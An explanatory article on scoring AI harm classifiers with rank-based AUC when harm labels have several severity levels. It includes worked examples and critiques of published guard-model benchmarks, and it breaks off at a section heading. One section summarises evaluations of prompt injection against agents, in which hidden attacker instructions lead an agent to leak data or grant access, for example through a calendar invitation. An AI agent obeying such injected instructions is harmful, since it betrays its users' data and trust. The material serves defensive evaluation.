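# Rank-based AUC for graded severity of AI outputs: scoring harm classifiers when harm comes in degrees

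## Harm scores, severity labels and the AUC

A harm classifier, also called a guard model or moderator, is a model that reads an AI system's output, often together with the prompt, and returns a verdict or a number for how harmful the output is. Developers run it on an assistant's replies before a user sees them, or on stored conversations afterwards, to decide what to block and what to send to a human reviewer. Evaluators test a harm classifier by running it on outputs that already carry labels and comparing its judgements with those labels. Most evaluations label outputs only as harmful or harmless, so a crude insult and a working recipe for a nerve agent can get the same label.

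The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is a standard measure for labels with two values. Rank-based measures of graded severity extend it to labels with several ordered levels. They are based on comparing two outputs with different labels to see whether the classifier gives the more harmful one the higher score. This comparison is easiest to understand with two labels.

### From an output to a harm score

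Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, describe a classifier that returns 14 harm scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm in its policy. It flags an item when any score reaches the threshold of 0.5. When the paper needs one harm score per item, it uses the largest of the 14. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide describes a similar output, with a yes-or-no field named "flagged" and category scores from 0 to 1. It defines a category score as the model's confidence that the content belongs in the category. A classifier can be certain that a text contains a mild insult, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean severe harm. Whether such a score also rises with severity has to be tested on data, and two-valued labels are not enough for that test.

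Some classifiers output a verdict without a score. Llama Guard, an early guard model from Meta, outputs "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token (a token is a word or a piece of one). *TWGuard* (2026) derives a harm score from the probability *p* that the model assigned to that token. The score is *p* if the token is "unsafe" and 1 − *p* if it is "safe", so a "safe" with probability 0.97 gets a harm score of 0.03.

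Other classifiers produce more than one score per reply. The guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) computes a probability of harm at every token as the assistant writes its reply. It flags the reply as unsafe once one token reaches 0.975 or two in a row reach 0.70. For benchmarks, Lenin and colleagues keep only whether this rule fired. To compute an AUC, an evaluator would first have to reduce the token probabilities to one number per reply, such as their maximum. *GLiGuard* (2026) also discards detail that classifiers provide. It compares guard models on prompts and responses from public benchmarks, and maps any judgement with more than two values onto the benchmark's own labels before scoring.

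The labels are also judgements, so when a classifier's output differs from a label, the label may be wrong. Ovalle and colleagues had a jury of language models label part of their training data. On a sample of 4,274 responses, the jury's labels matched the majority vote of three human annotators 83% of the time.

### Thresholds and the ROC curve

Each threshold gives the classifier a true positive rate, which is the share of harmful outputs it flags, and a false positive rate, which is the share of harmless outputs it flags. Each rate is calculated within its own group, so neither depends on how common harmful outputs are in the test set. When the threshold is above every score, both rates are 0. As the threshold falls, the classifier flags more outputs, and both rates rise until they reach 1.

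The ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic", a name from signal processing) plots the true positive rate on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis, with one point for each threshold and straight lines between neighbouring points. If a classifier scores every harmful output higher than every harmless one, the curve runs up the left edge of the plot and along the top. If the scores are unrelated to harm, the curve stays near the diagonal.

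A classifier's performance at one point on the curve is a poor guide to its performance at other points. Ovalle and colleagues compared models on their own benchmark by F1, which combines the true positive rate with the share of flagged items that are harmful. At default settings, their classifier scored 88.8% on user requests, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model prompted with the same policy, scored 88.5%. They then set each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of safe requests. Their classifier still caught 78.6% of the harmful requests, while DeepSeek caught only 46.6%. Ovalle and colleagues attribute this to reasoning models' scores bunching near 0 and 1, so that a higher threshold drops many true violations along with the false alarms.

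### The AUC as a count of pairs

The AUC is the area under the ROC curve, as a fraction of the unit square. It is also a count of pairs, and for graded severity the count is the more useful definition. Compare every harmful output with every harmless one. Score 1 when the harmful output has the higher harm score, 1/2 when the two tie and 0 when the harmless one is higher, then divide the total by the number of pairs. Gneiting and Walz (2021), in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*, write the rule for a single pair as a function *s*, where $s(x, x')$ is 1 if $x < x'$, 1/2 if $x = x'$ and 0 otherwise. With $n_0$ harmless outputs scoring $x_{01}, x_{02}, \dots$ and $n_1$ harmful outputs scoring $x_{11}, x_{12}, \dots$,

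$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_0 n_1} \sum_{a=1}^{n_0} \sum_{b=1}^{n_1} s(x_{0a}, x_{1b}).$$

This is the probability that a random harmful output scores above a random harmless one, if a coin toss settles the ties.

Suppose a classifier gives three harmful outputs the scores 0.92, 0.70 and 0.40, and three harmless outputs the scores 0.70, 0.30 and 0.10. There are nine pairs of one harmful and one harmless output.

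| | Harmless 0.70 | Harmless 0.30 | Harmless 0.10 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful 0.92 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Harmful 0.70 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Harmful 0.40 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The total is 7.5, and the AUC is 7.5/9, or about 0.83.

The total before division is the Mann-Whitney *U*, a statistic used to test whether one group tends to have higher values than another. Its maximum is the number of pairs, $n_0 n_1$, so the AUC is *U* divided by its maximum. Ranking the scores gives *U* without comparing every pair, which saves work when a test set has thousands of outputs. In the example, we rank all six scores from lowest to highest and give tied scores the average of their places: 0.10 has rank 1, 0.30 rank 2, 0.40 rank 3, both 0.70s rank 4.5, and 0.92 rank 6. The harmful outputs' ranks add up to 3 + 4.5 + 6 = 13.5. The smallest possible rank sum for three outputs is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, and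 *U* is the excess over that minimum, 13.5 − 6 = 7.5.

The same example shows why the count equals the area. The unit square can be divided into nine cells, one for each pair. As the threshold falls, the ROC curve rises by a third whenever the threshold passes a harmful output and moves right by a third whenever it passes a harmless one. A cell lies entirely under the curve exactly when the threshold passes its harmful output first. At 0.70 the threshold passes one output of each kind at once, so the curve crosses that cell diagonally and leaves half of it underneath. The one-half rule for ties therefore follows from the straight lines of the ROC curve.

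### What the count implies

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring all six scores, or applying any other strictly increasing function, leaves it at 0.83. A function that is not strictly increasing can merge different scores and create ties. If the example is reduced to verdicts at a threshold of 0.5, two harmful outputs and one harmless one share the score 1, and the other three share the score 0. Four of the nine pairs are then tied, four are in the right order and one is in the wrong order, so the AUC falls to 6/9, or 0.67. When a classifier returns only a few distinct values, ties, each counted as one-half, can therefore contribute a large part of the AUC.

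An AUC of 0.5 is chance level. Scores unrelated to harm put half the pairs in the right order on average. A classifier that gives every output the same score gets exactly 0.5, because every pair ties and a tie counts as half. If the AUC is below 0.5, reversing the order of the scores would raise it above 0.5.

Some statisticians prefer a scale on which chance is 0. Somers' *D* is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered ones, divided by the number of pairs with different labels. In the example seven pairs are right, one is wrong and one ties, so *D* is 6/9, or 0.67. With two labels the relation is always

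$$D = 2 \times \text{AUC} - 1,$$

because a tie adds nothing to *D* and one half to the AUC. There is a trap here for anyone who takes *D* from a statistics package. The coefficient is asymmetric, and if score and label swap roles, the denominator becomes the number of pairs with different scores. Of the 15 possible pairs among the six outputs, 14 have different scores, and *D* computed that way is 6/14, or 0.43, which no longer matches the AUC.

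### Potential and actual usefulness

Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, Gneiting and Walz describe it as a measure of potential predictive ability. It measures how well the scores could separate harmful from harmless outputs if someone chose the threshold well. A classifier's performance in use depends on the threshold its operator sets. In the squared-score example, a threshold of 0.5 on the original scores catches two of the three harmful outputs and wrongly flags one harmless output. After squaring, the same threshold catches one harmful output and flags no harmless ones, although the AUC is unchanged. Model updates can also change the scores, and OpenAI warns that it keeps upgrading its moderation model and that policies built on the category scores may need recalibration.

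The AUC covers the whole ROC curve, including false positive rates that no operator would accept. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) tests detectors that identify harmful prompts from the internal activations of 12 language models. All the detectors that learned from labelled examples had AUCs above 0.96, so they look interchangeable by that measure. Yet at a false positive rate of 1%, their true positive rates differed by as much as 0.34 from one model to another. False positive rates from 0 to 1% take up a hundredth of the ROC plot's width, so a gap of 0.34 across that entire range changes the AUC by only 0.0034.

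Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, go further and call the AUC unsuitable as an overall measure of performance. One reason they give is that it ignores calibration, which is how well a score's value matches what it is supposed to mean (on a probability scale, about 80% of the outputs that score 0.8 should be harmful). They also repeat an argument by the statistician David Hand. For calibrated scores, the AUC amounts to an average loss over different trade-offs between false alarms and misses, but the weight of each trade-off depends on how the classifier's own scores are spread, so two classifiers' losses can be averaged under different weights. This is a serious objection to choosing a classifier for deployment by its AUC alone. It has much less force when the AUC is used only to measure whether the scores put outputs in the right order,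 which is also what the measures for graded severity assess.

### Ordinal and interval scales

The question of spacing also applies to severity labels. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) classified scales by which changes to their numbers preserve the information they carry. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, shows only which of two things is greater, so any renumbering that keeps the order preserves that information. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences between numbers also represent equal differences in the quantity measured, so only the unit and zero point can be changed.

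Azure AI Content Safety, a moderation service from Microsoft, grades text from 0 to 7. Microsoft's *Harm categories* guide says the level should indicate how severe the consequences of showing the content would be. Customers can also ask for a shorter scale of 0, 2, 4 and 6, which merges neighbouring levels in pairs. The interface description, *Content Safety Service*, says the number "increases with the severity of the input content". This definition is ordinal, so it doesn't specify whether the step from 0 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 6.

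The difference matters when someone takes an average. Suppose one assistant produces four outputs at severity levels 0, 0, 0 and 3, and another produces four at level 1. Their mean severities are 0.75 and 1, so the first assistant looks safer. If the top level is renumbered as 10 because its content is so much worse than the rest, the order of the levels stays the same, but the means become 2.5 and 1, and the second assistant looks safer. Stevens admitted that averages of ordinal data often lead to fruitful results, but he pointed out that they are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal. It is easy to assume equal steps without noticing. For example, Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Azure Content Safety* describes a tool that divides Microsoft's severity level by 7 to get a "normalized" score. Division keeps the order, so it cannot affect an AUC, but averaging the resulting fractions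 treats the eight levels as evenly spaced.

Counting correctly ordered pairs needs only an ordinal scale. Stevens argued that even rank correlation needs more, because it treats successive ranks as equally far apart. His objection is relevant to any coefficient that gives some pairs more weight than others.

### Notation for several levels

Let the severity levels run from 0, harmless, up to *K*, the most severe, and let $n_i$ be the number of test outputs at level *i*. For two levels *i* < *j*, the pairwise AUC $A_{ij}$ is the AUC computed from the outputs at those two levels alone, with level *j* in the role of the harmful group:

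$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{n_i n_j} \sum_{a=1}^{n_i} \sum_{b=1}^{n_j} s(x_{ia}, x_{jb}),$$

where $x_{ia}$ is the harm score of the *a*-th output at level *i*. With two levels, *K* is 1 and $A_{01}$ is the ordinary AUC. Four levels, such as Microsoft's safe, low, medium and high, give six pairwise AUCs.

Suppose that, of the six outputs, the harmful ones with scores 0.92 and 0.70 are at level 1 and the one with score 0.40 is at level 2. Then $n_0 = 3$, $n_1 = 2$ and $n_2 = 1$. The classifier separates the mildly harmful outputs from the harmless ones well, with $A_{01} = 5.5/6$, or 0.92. It separates the severe output from the harmless ones less well, with $A_{02} = 2/3$. The value of $A_{12}$ is 0 because the severe output scores below both of the milder ones. The AUC for harmful against harmless is still 0.83.

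## What a harmful-or-not score leaves out

An evaluator who has several severity levels can still compute an ordinary AUC by choosing a cut, the level at and above which outputs count as harmful. With the cut at level 1, the harmful group contains $n_+ = n_1 + \dots + n_K$ outputs. Comparing the harmless outputs with those at level *j* adds $n_0 n_j A_{0j}$ to the count of correctly ordered pairs. Summing over the levels and dividing by all $n_0 n_+$ pairs gives

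$$\text{AUC} = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{n_j}{n_+} A_{0j}.$$

The AUC is therefore a weighted average of pairwise AUCs, each comparing one harmful level with level 0. Each level's weight is its share of the harmful outputs. Pairs of harmful outputs never count, however much they differ in severity. In the six-output example, the weights are 2/3 for level 1 and 1/3 for level 2, so the AUC of 0.83 does not include $A_{12} = 0$.

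The AUC for harmful versus harmless outputs is a weighted average of the AUCs for each severity level. The weights depend on the share of harmful outputs at each level, not on how severe each level is. Suppose a test set has 1,000 harmful outputs, with 990 at level 1 and 10 at level 3. A classifier that scores every level 1 output above every harmless one, and every level 3 output below every harmless one, has an AUC of 0.99. On a test set with equal numbers at the two levels, the same classifier would have an AUC of 0.50.

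Raising the cut changes which pairs count. For a cut at level *c*, the formula becomes

$$\text{AUC}_c = \frac{\sum_{i<c}\sum_{j\ge c} n_i n_j A_{ij}}{\left(\sum_{i<c} n_i\right)\left(\sum_{j\ge c} n_j\right)}.$$

A cut at level 2 includes the comparison between levels 1 and 2 but omits the one between levels 0 and 1. With three or more levels, no single cut covers every pair of levels.

### Three classifiers on ten outputs

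In this example, four outputs are at level 0, three at level 1, two at level 2 and one at level 3. Three classifiers, P, Q and R, rank these ten outputs as follows.

| Classifier | Severity levels, from lowest harm score to highest |
|---|---|
| P | 0, 0, 0, 0, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 |
| Q | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 |
| R | 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 |

P separates harmful outputs from harmless ones perfectly but ranks the harmful ones in reverse order of severity. Q and R each make one mistake, which is to give a harmful output the lowest score of all. In Q that output is mildly harmful, and in R it is the most harmful one.

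| Classifier | AUC, cut at level 1 | AUC, cut at level 2 | AUC, cut at level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.000 | 0.571 | 0.444 |
| Q | 0.833 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| R | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.000 |

With the cut at level 1, there are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a harmful and a harmless output. P orders all of them correctly. Q and R each get four wrong, because each puts one harmful output below the four harmless ones, and which harmful output it is doesn't affect the AUC. The ten outputs also form 11 pairs of harmful outputs at different levels. P has a higher AUC than Q even though it orders all 11 of these pairs wrongly and Q orders them all correctly.

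The other two cuts, at levels 2 and 3, reverse that result, but neither captures Q's one mistake. Q's AUC is 1.000 at both because the mistake involves two outputs on the same side of the cut. An evaluator who reported all three columns would see the differences between the classifiers, but most evaluations report only one.

### Detection rates by severity level

P and R are invented, but the available evidence shows large differences between levels for real classifiers too. In *BingoGuard*, Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) tested their own classifier and six models from 2024 on 988 responses with expert severity labels. On their scale, level 0 is safe and levels 1 to 4 are increasingly harmful. For privacy invasion, for example, a level-1 response discusses the subject, while a level-4 response gives instructions that someone could act on. The table shows the percentage of responses that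 each model called unsafe.

| Classifier | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard2 | 8.5 | 39.7 | 73.4 | 65.6 | 52.3 |
| LlamaGuard3 | 10.2 | 46.4 | 77.3 | 75.3 | 58.6 |
| WildGuard | 6.5 | 50.0 | 86.0 | 83.4 | 65.2 |
| MD-Judge | 17.2 | 62.3 | 90.3 | 90.4 | 72.3 |
| ShieldGemma | 14.7 | 69.9 | 93.6 | 94.3 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4o | 21.1 | 68.5 | 93.4 | 93.3 | 76.5 |
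| BingoGuard | 19.3 | 75.2 | 95.2 | 96.7 | 79.4 |

The last column is an average weighted by the mix of levels in the test set, as the AUC is. LlamaGuard3's 58.6% would be 52.3% if all four levels had equal shares, and about 76% if the test set had only levels 3 and 4 in equal numbers. The 58.6% alone doesn't show whether the missed responses were mostly mild. Many were mild, but LlamaGuard3 also missed a quarter of the responses at the highest level.

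The low detection rates at level 1 are weaker evidence of failure than they look, because a classifier that passes a level-1 response may have learned a higher threshold for harm. Yin and colleagues left level-1 responses out of the training data for their own classifier's safe-or-unsafe task. Including them had improved detection on their own test set but hurt results on other benchmarks, and they suggest this may be because other policies treat such responses as safe. A higher threshold is a much less plausible explanation for a miss at level 4.

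LlamaGuard2, LlamaGuard3 and WildGuard did best at level 3. LlamaGuard3 did only 2 percentage points worse at level 4, the highest level, which is well within sampling error for a test set of this size. LlamaGuard2's gap of 7.8 points is less likely to be sampling error. Yin and colleagues suspect that WildGuard's training data fell mostly in levels 3 and 4. This could explain its poor detection at levels 1 and 2, but not why it did worse at level 4 than at level 3.

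### Harm scores among harmful outputs

Detection rates also limit the possible values of the pairwise AUCs. If a classifier flags one output and passes another, the flagged one has the higher harm score. LlamaGuard3 flags 77.3% of level-3 responses and passes 89.8% of level-1 responses, so the level-3 response scores higher in at least 0.773 × 0.898, or 69%, of the pairs from these two levels, and $A_{13}$ is at least 0.69. For levels 3 and 4, the same reasoning shows only that $A_{34}$ is between 0.17 and 0.81. An evaluator needs the scores themselves to learn how a classifier orders the outputs it flags.

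Yin and colleagues averaged the probability that each model gave to the word "unsafe" at each severity level. For LlamaGuard3 and MD-Judge, the average did not rise steadily with severity. For LlamaGuard3 and BingoGuard, it was above 0.9 at every level. Yin and colleagues conclude that this probability is only weakly correlated with severity.

That conclusion probably applies to fewer outputs than it seems to. LlamaGuard3 passed 89.8% of the level-1 responses. If it passes a response whenever the probability of "unsafe" is below one half, the average probability over all level-1 responses can't exceed about 0.55. An average above 0.9 makes sense only if it covers just the responses that LlamaGuard3 flagged. Across all harmful outputs, its scores rise with severity, at least from level 1 to level 3, but among flagged outputs the size of the score adds little information about severity.

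A second check avoids this problem by comparing different responses to the same query. The test set has 279 queries with more than one response. The scores ranked the responses in a different order from the severity levels for 56 of these queries (20%) with LlamaGuard3, 70 (25%) with MD-Judge and 80 (29%) with BingoGuard. Random scores would get at least half of such queries wrong, so the scores carry some information about severity. But BingoGuard, which had the best detection rate, also had the most queries out of order. P shows the same pattern more strongly.

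BingoGuard can also predict a severity level as a separate task. Its F1 on that task, averaged over the levels, was 78.4, compared with 54.3 for GPT-4o given five worked examples. So a model may have learned a good deal about severity that its probability of "unsafe" doesn't reflect. An evaluator should check which of a classifier's outputs is meant to track severity before computing anything from it.

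### Tests of newer classifiers

Few tests of this kind cover newer models. *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) compared harm scores with human ratings on content that requires knowledge of Southeast Asian cultures. It grouped the ratings, which run from 0 to 1, into three equal bins: safe, sensitive and harmful. The scores of Qwen3Guard, a guard model that Alibaba released in 2025, overlapped substantially between bins, as did those of LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma. The SEA-Guard models, which Tasawong and colleagues trained on regional material, separated the bins better and correlated more strongly with the ratings, but every model had trouble with the sensitive bin.

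This is the most direct evidence that the problem persisted in models after 2024, but it comes from unusually difficult content. Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter version scored 54.2 out of 100 on the paper's main binary measure for this subset's English prompts, compared with 98.7 for more ordinary English cultural prompts. A model that can barely tell harmful from harmless content in a domain is unlikely to grade severity well there, though its scores might track severity better on familiar material.

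Most recent evaluations report results by type of harm instead. *BELLS-O* (2026) uses 100 harmful prompt-response pairs in each of 11 categories. On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content, Qwen3Guard in strict mode detected all 100, and Llama Guard 4 detected 77.4% on average over repeated runs. At the 5% false-positive limit, the classifier from Ovalle and colleagues caught 61.1% of harmful requests about chemical weapons, well below its overall rate.

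Such breakdowns are useful, and a miss in the chemical weapons category sounds worse than a miss in most others. But outputs within a category can still differ greatly in severity. Llama Guard 4's detection rate would be the same whether the pairs it missed were all vague remarks about toxic substances or included the most detailed answers in the set.

Even evaluations that grade severity on several levels may check those grades at only one threshold. *MHSafeEval* (2026) uses a language model to grade simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 5. To check the grades, two experts judged 100 conversations as harmful or not, and the analysis compared their verdicts with the model's grades after merging levels 2 to 5. Agreement was between 77.9% and 86.8%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.33 and 0.39. The paper takes these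 results as support for its severity scale, but they support at most the boundary between levels 1 and 2, because they would have been identical if the model had swapped every 3 with every 5.

### The same classifier at three cuts

The choice of cut can also decide which classifier looks best. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a benchmark called FlexBench, which has 2,000 prompts and 2,000 prompt-response pairs. Human annotators helped place each item in one of five tiers: benign, low, moderate, high or extreme. The paper scores classifiers at three cuts. The strict cut counts everything above benign as harmful, the moderate cut counts everything above low, and the loose cut counts everything above moderate.

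Their measure is F1. If TP is the number of harmful items that a classifier flags, FP the number of safe items it flags and FN the number of harmful items it misses, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP} + \text{FP} + \text{FN}}.$$

On prompts, Qwen3Guard's F1 fell from 83.0 at the strict cut to 75.2 at the moderate cut and 67.1 at the loose cut, a total drop of 15.9 points, or 19.2% of the starting value. Ding and colleagues interpret this drop as a sign that the classifier is brittle when the definition of harm changes. They chose a new threshold for each cut on separate validation data, so a badly placed threshold is not the obvious explanation.

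F1 falls partly because it depends on the share of items counted as harmful. Each half of FlexBench has 1,000 benign items and 250 in each of the other tiers, so that share drops from 50% to 37.5% to 25% as the cut rises. A classifier that flags everything, for example, has an F1 of 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of harmful items.

| Cut | Harmful share | F1 from flagging everything | Qwen3Guard, prompts | Qwen3Guard, responses | FlexGuard, prompts |
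|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 66.7 | 83.0 | 69.2 | 84.0 |
| Moderate | 37.5% | 54.5 | 75.2 | 81.2 | 83.1 |
| Loose | 25% | 40.0 | 67.1 | 79.5 | 78.3 |

Suppose a classifier catches 85% of harmful items and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones at every cut. This effect alone would lower its F1 from 82.9 to 77.9 to 69.4, which is most of Qwen3Guard's 16-point fall. With other rates, the effect could be much smaller or even larger. Ding and colleagues don't report Qwen3Guard's rates, so we can't tell how many of the 16 points are due to the classifier itself.

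Some of the published F1 scores are exactly what flagging everything would give. LlamaGuard3 scores 66.67 at the strict cut on both prompts and responses, and WildGuard scores 66.67 and 54.55 on responses at the strict and moderate cuts. Tuning for F1 when half the items are harmful could plausibly produce a threshold low enough to flag everything, especially for LlamaGuard3, whose own verdicts scored only 48.28 on prompts at the strict cut. But a matching score doesn't prove that everything was flagged. WildGuard's own verdicts, without any tuning, also scored 66.67 on responses at the strict cut, yet they scored 77.54 at the moderate cut, which would be impossible if it had flagged everything. The tuned score of 54.55 at the moderate cut is therefore strange, since it is 23 points below the untuned score, and it may reflect how the threshold was chosen more than how well WildGuard performs.

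Comparing classifiers at the same cut is safer, because the share of harmful items is the same for all of them. These comparisons still show that the cut matters. On prompts, Qwen3Guard beat ByteDance's general-purpose model Doubao-1.8 by 4.9 points at the strict cut and lost to it by 6.7 at the loose cut. On responses, Qwen3Guard's F1 rose by 10 points from the strict cut to the loose one, although the falling share of harmful items would tend to lower it. FlexGuard, a classifier that Ding and colleagues trained to score severity from 0 to 100, lost less than 6 points on prompts across the three cuts, but it had an advantage because its training data and the benchmark's labels were based on the same scoring criteria.

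The clearest example is Qwen3Guard's middle category, "controversial", which strict mode counts as unsafe and loose mode counts as safe, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). Both modes use the same model and differ only in where they draw the line. On FlexBench's prompts, strict mode scored 82.6 and loose mode 58.0 at the strict cut. At the loose cut, strict mode scored 54.8 and loose mode 66.7.

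Public benchmarks with two-valued labels have cuts too, though these may be unwritten. Ding and colleagues ran both modes of Qwen3Guard on several of them. On ToxicChat, a set of prompts from real users, loose mode had an F1 of 81.3 and strict mode 63.8. On Aegis 2.0, loose mode had 82.4 and strict mode 86.2. The 17.5-point difference on ToxicChat therefore reflects only where the classifier and the benchmark place their cuts. The technical report's averages use the better mode for each benchmark. That is a reasonable way to show what the model can do, but an operator has to choose a mode before seeing the labels.

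Unlike F1, the AUC doesn't depend on how common harmful outputs are, but it can still change with the cut. Moving the cut from strict to loose puts 500 low-tier and moderate-tier items into the safe group, and these are much harder to separate from the high tier than benign items are. That alone can lower a classifier's AUC, and in that case the drop gives some information about how the classifier orders the harmful tiers.

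### The severity of agents' actions

Evaluations of agents that can send email, edit files or share documents have the same problem. A common test is to hide an attacker's instructions in data the agent reads and record whether the attack succeeds. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, points out that this test gives the same result for an agent that saves an attacker's note in a private file as for one that gives an outsider permanent access to a sensitive document.

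Owiredu-Ashley instead proposes a seven-level scale, from L0 (no harmful effect) to L6 (a chain of increasingly harmful actions). The levels in between depend on whether a control blocked the action, whether the user can undo it, whether it affects other people and whether it gives someone new access. A program assigns the level from the log of the agent's actions. In 410 episodes from an existing benchmark, Owiredu-Ashley found three cases in which the success rate was misleading.

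In the first, a defence that removed dangerous tools cut the success rate from 40% to 0%. In one of the 55 defended episodes, the agent still reached the attacker by adding the attacker's address to a calendar invitation. The benchmark missed this because its check covered only emails. A yes-or-no check that also covered calendar invitations would have caught it, so the problem was the check's coverage, not its yes-or-no format.

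The second case does depend on severity. A defence that marks untrusted text with special delimiters lowered the attack success rate for GPT-4o mini from 48% to 40%, but the number of episodes at the top two severity levels rose from one to three out of 50. That increase could easily be chance. If a larger test showed the same pattern, the defence would be making successful attacks less common but more severe.

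In the third case, nearly all the harm came from one of four models. A single success rate for the whole group would hide this, but ordinary success rates for each model would show it just as well, with 48% for GPT-4o mini and 0% for the other three. Together, the cases give good reason to look at severity but little evidence that doing so changes a decision.

Owiredu-Ashley also had three language models grade 188 of the episodes from a plain description of the agent's actions. Their grades agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91 (where 1 is perfect agreement). But the program had placed 94 of these episodes at L0 and 79 at L4, which leaves 15 for all the other levels. The high agreement therefore mostly means that the models could distinguish harmless episodes from ones that affected another person, which is close to a yes-or-no question. There were only three L6 episodes, and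 all three models graded each of them as L4.

### When one line is enough

Scoring classifiers with two-valued labels can be reasonable. Many operators have one policy and one response to a violation. If an assistant blocks everything above a threshold, the user sees no difference between a blocked reply that scored 0.8 and one that scored 0.99. The pairs that matter have one output on each side of the policy line, and an AUC with its cut at that line counts exactly those pairs. Two-valued labels also spare annotators from deciding how bad each output is. Severity labels don't necessarily improve the basic task, either. When Yin and colleagues trained BingoGuard with severity labels, its detection rate on their test set was 79.2%, compared with 78.9% without them.

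The argument works for the outputs that a classifier blocks, but not for the ones it misses. What gets through still matters to an operator with a single line and a single response, and Q lets through a mild output where R lets through the gravest one. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, grades AI assistants' unsafe responses on four levels that combine how severe the harm could be with how likely it is. It finds that a new training method made the remaining failures less severe, which a failure rate alone would not have shown. Averages can also hide rare, serious failures. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) finds that most replies are less severe than their prompts, but a small group are more severe. Overall measures of the final replies obscure that group.

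The argument also fails when people use harm scores to decide what to review first. Ovalle and colleagues recommend using their classifier's highest category score to prioritise conversations for review. Suppose a reviewer has time for three of the ten outputs in the earlier example and takes those with the highest scores. Q gives the reviewer the level-3 output and both level-2 outputs. R gives both level-2 outputs and one level-1 output. P, which has a perfect AUC of 1.000, gives three level-1 outputs.

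Whether an evaluator needs more than a binary AUC therefore depends on how the operator will use the scores. The binary AUC is enough if the line between harmful and harmless is settled, the operator treats every flagged output the same way, and all misses are about equally bad. If some misses are much worse than others, a table of detection rates or of $A_{0j}$ for each severity level will show where they fall without requiring a new statistic. The evaluator needs a coefficient that also includes pairs of two harmful outputs only when the scores will set the order of a review queue or when the line may move.

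## Building a severity scale and labelling outputs

An evaluator needs test outputs with several levels of severity to rank harmful outputs against one another. Published scales define severity differently, so the same harm scores can look well ordered on one scale and badly ordered on another.

### What the label describes

Most datasets grade a response as an answer to its prompt. Labelling the text of the response alone is simpler, but it often fails because "yes, twice that amount" can be harmless or deadly depending on the question. Yin and colleagues argue that the prompt itself affects the level of risk, since a question about which knives are sharpest is less severe than one about building a bomb.

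A harmful prompt doesn't have to count against the response, though. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) tells its model judge to grade only the response and to use the prompt just to see what the response complies with. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) follows a similar rule for 265,000 question-and-answer pairs, counting a safe answer to a dangerous question as safe. Plain facts are harder to classify. When *CourtGuard* (2026) applied a stricter rubric to this dataset, most of the labels that changed were for answers that stated harm-related facts neutrally but could still help someone cause harm.

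Some severity labels describe only the prompt. In *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark of prompts that combine images and text, GPT-4o scores how much harm the intent behind a request could cause, and disguised versions of the request are given the plain version's score. These scores help in choosing test prompts, but they can't grade outputs, because a refusal and a full answer to the same prompt would get the same score.

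For agents, the label can describe an action and its effects, as on Owiredu-Ashley's scale.

### How many levels

Harm judges already use scales of very different lengths. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) lists yes-or-no verdicts, five-level ratings and scores from 1 to 10. A longer scale gives an evaluator more pairs to count. With $N$ outputs, of which $n_i$ are at level *i*, the number of pairs with different levels is

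$$\frac{1}{2}\left(N^2 - \sum_{i=0}^{K} n_i^2\right).$$

With only two levels, the 1,000 benign and 1,000 harmful items in each half of FlexBench form 1,000,000 pairs of items at different levels. Splitting the harmful items into a lower and an upper half creates a third level and adds 250,000 pairs. Using all four harmful tiers, for five levels in total, adds only 125,000 more. Those last pairs come from neighbouring tiers, where raters are most likely to disagree about which output is worse.

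Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, say that a coarse scale frustrates raters who want to place an item between two points, while a fine one may overwhelm them and make their ratings less consistent. There is little direct evidence on how fine a scale for harm should be. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models rate 150 items from six benchmarks, one of which covers toxic text. The average human and average model scores agreed best on a scale from 0 to 5 and worst on one from 0 to 10.

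This result only weakly supports short scales. If length were the problem, the study's 0-to-100 scale should have done worst, but it didn't. Raters could also use fractions on all three scales, so the experiment varied the range of the numbers rather than the number of available levels. Li and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which human raters were more consistent on fine scales than on coarse ones.

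A more practical limit on the number of levels is whether the rubric can describe them clearly enough for two people to tell them apart. Some levels may not exist for every kind of harm. Ji and colleagues use three harmful levels (minor, moderate and severe), but they list no severe form of copyright infringement and no minor form of human trafficking.

### What each level means

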